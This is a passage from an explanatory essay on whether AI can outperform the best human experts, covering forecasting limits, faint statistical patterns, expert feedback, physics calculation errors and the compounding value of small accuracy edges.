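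Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current kind of AI will be better than people at choosing believable assumptions. Their evidence is that machine-learning researchers mostly fill in missing data with the same doubtful assumptions other researchers use. This criticism of the methods is fair, but it doesn't test how well a current language model would judge which assumption fits a particular poll. They also accept that AI might one day find a better approach that people can't currently imagine.

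Forecasting research gives the argument some support. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post from November 2026, says that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It has done less well on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was significantly worse at these questions. In November, experts still thought it was worse than top superforecasters, though a new test was under way.

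A lack of data limits both people and machines, but it doesn't make human performance the ceiling. A machine could find an answer that people had overlooked in existing records, or design an experiment that gets the missing data sooner than people would.

### Patterns too faint for people

Some of what looks like irreducible error may be patterns that people can't see. Smith's "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp, would be an example. They would lie between the simple laws people can write down and chaos that nobody can use.

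When an outcome depends on many weak factors, people may greatly underestimate how predictable it is. Suppose 1,000 independent factors each have a correlation of 0.02 with some outcome. Each factor accounts for $0.02^2$, or 0.04%, of the variation. Someone who keeps track of seven of them can account for about 0.3% and would reasonably conclude that the outcome is nearly all chance. A machine that used all 1,000 could account for 40%.

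But it would need a lot of data to find them. Distinguishing one such factor from chance takes about 20,000 cases, and the United States has held only 60 presidential elections. Language models could learn the diffuse patterns of language because people had written trillions of words. Smith's idea is therefore most promising where data are plentiful, and gives less reason to expect great improvements in predicting rare political events.

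Factories may be one such place. On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chip-making machines. He argues that nobody there could explain the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. If sensors recorded everything that workers and machines did, an AI might combine the tricks and suggest improvements for the factory to test. No employee has all that information, so the gain would come from handling more data rather than from being cleverer about the same data.

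### Comparing fields

How well experts perform is a poor guide to how much room is left above them. Sotala cites research by James Shanteau that found good performance among weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists, and poor performance among personnel selectors, parole officers and stockbrokers. Shanteau links the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster soon learns whether it rained, but someone who rejects a job applicant never finds out how good that person would have been. Poor performance might therefore mean that experts have had no chance to learn, which would leave plenty of room for a system with better records. It might also mean that outcomes are mostly luck, which is probably largely true for stockbrokers.

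Theoretical physics contains both kinds of problem. Working out what an accepted theory implies is like mathematics, since the answer is fixed and there is no irreducible error. People are slow at this and make mistakes. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll calculated a small correction to the electron's magnetism. Seven years later, other physicists found that errors had made one coefficient about nine times too large. In 2007 Tatsumi Aoyama and colleagues redid a much longer calculation of the same quantity with automatically generated code and found another error. Machines could be much faster and more reliable at this work. But no calculation can show which of several consistent theories describes the world, and an experiment to decide between them may take decades to build.

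| Task | What limits the best possible result | Room above the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Correct play always draws | None |
| Predicting sports results | Leagues keep teams evenly matched | Probably little, since markets barely beat simple models |
| Predicting daily weather | Small errors grow quickly | Some, but more likely days than months |
| Predicting political events | An unknown mixture of chance and missing facts | Unknown, with bots and professionals now level |
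| Choosing whom to hire | Human behaviour is partly unpredictable | Possibly a lot, since experts get poor feedback |
| Calculating what a physical theory implies | Computing time | A lot, since human errors have lasted for years |
| Proving theorems | Some statements have no proof | A lot, since AI has solved problems that defeated people |

The table ranks tasks by quality alone, but a machine that is no more accurate than an expert can still be much faster and cheaper. Alexander asked one AI forecaster whether people would halve the rate of colds by 2040. It read 212 sources and answered in five minutes for $8. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

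A small lead in accuracy can also add up over many decisions. Someone who wins 54% of their even-money bets, and stakes 8% of their money each time, will typically have about 25 times as much after 1,000 bets. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander asked whether the developer could multiply the money by the same factor again, and was told no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited and the AI had already taken it.
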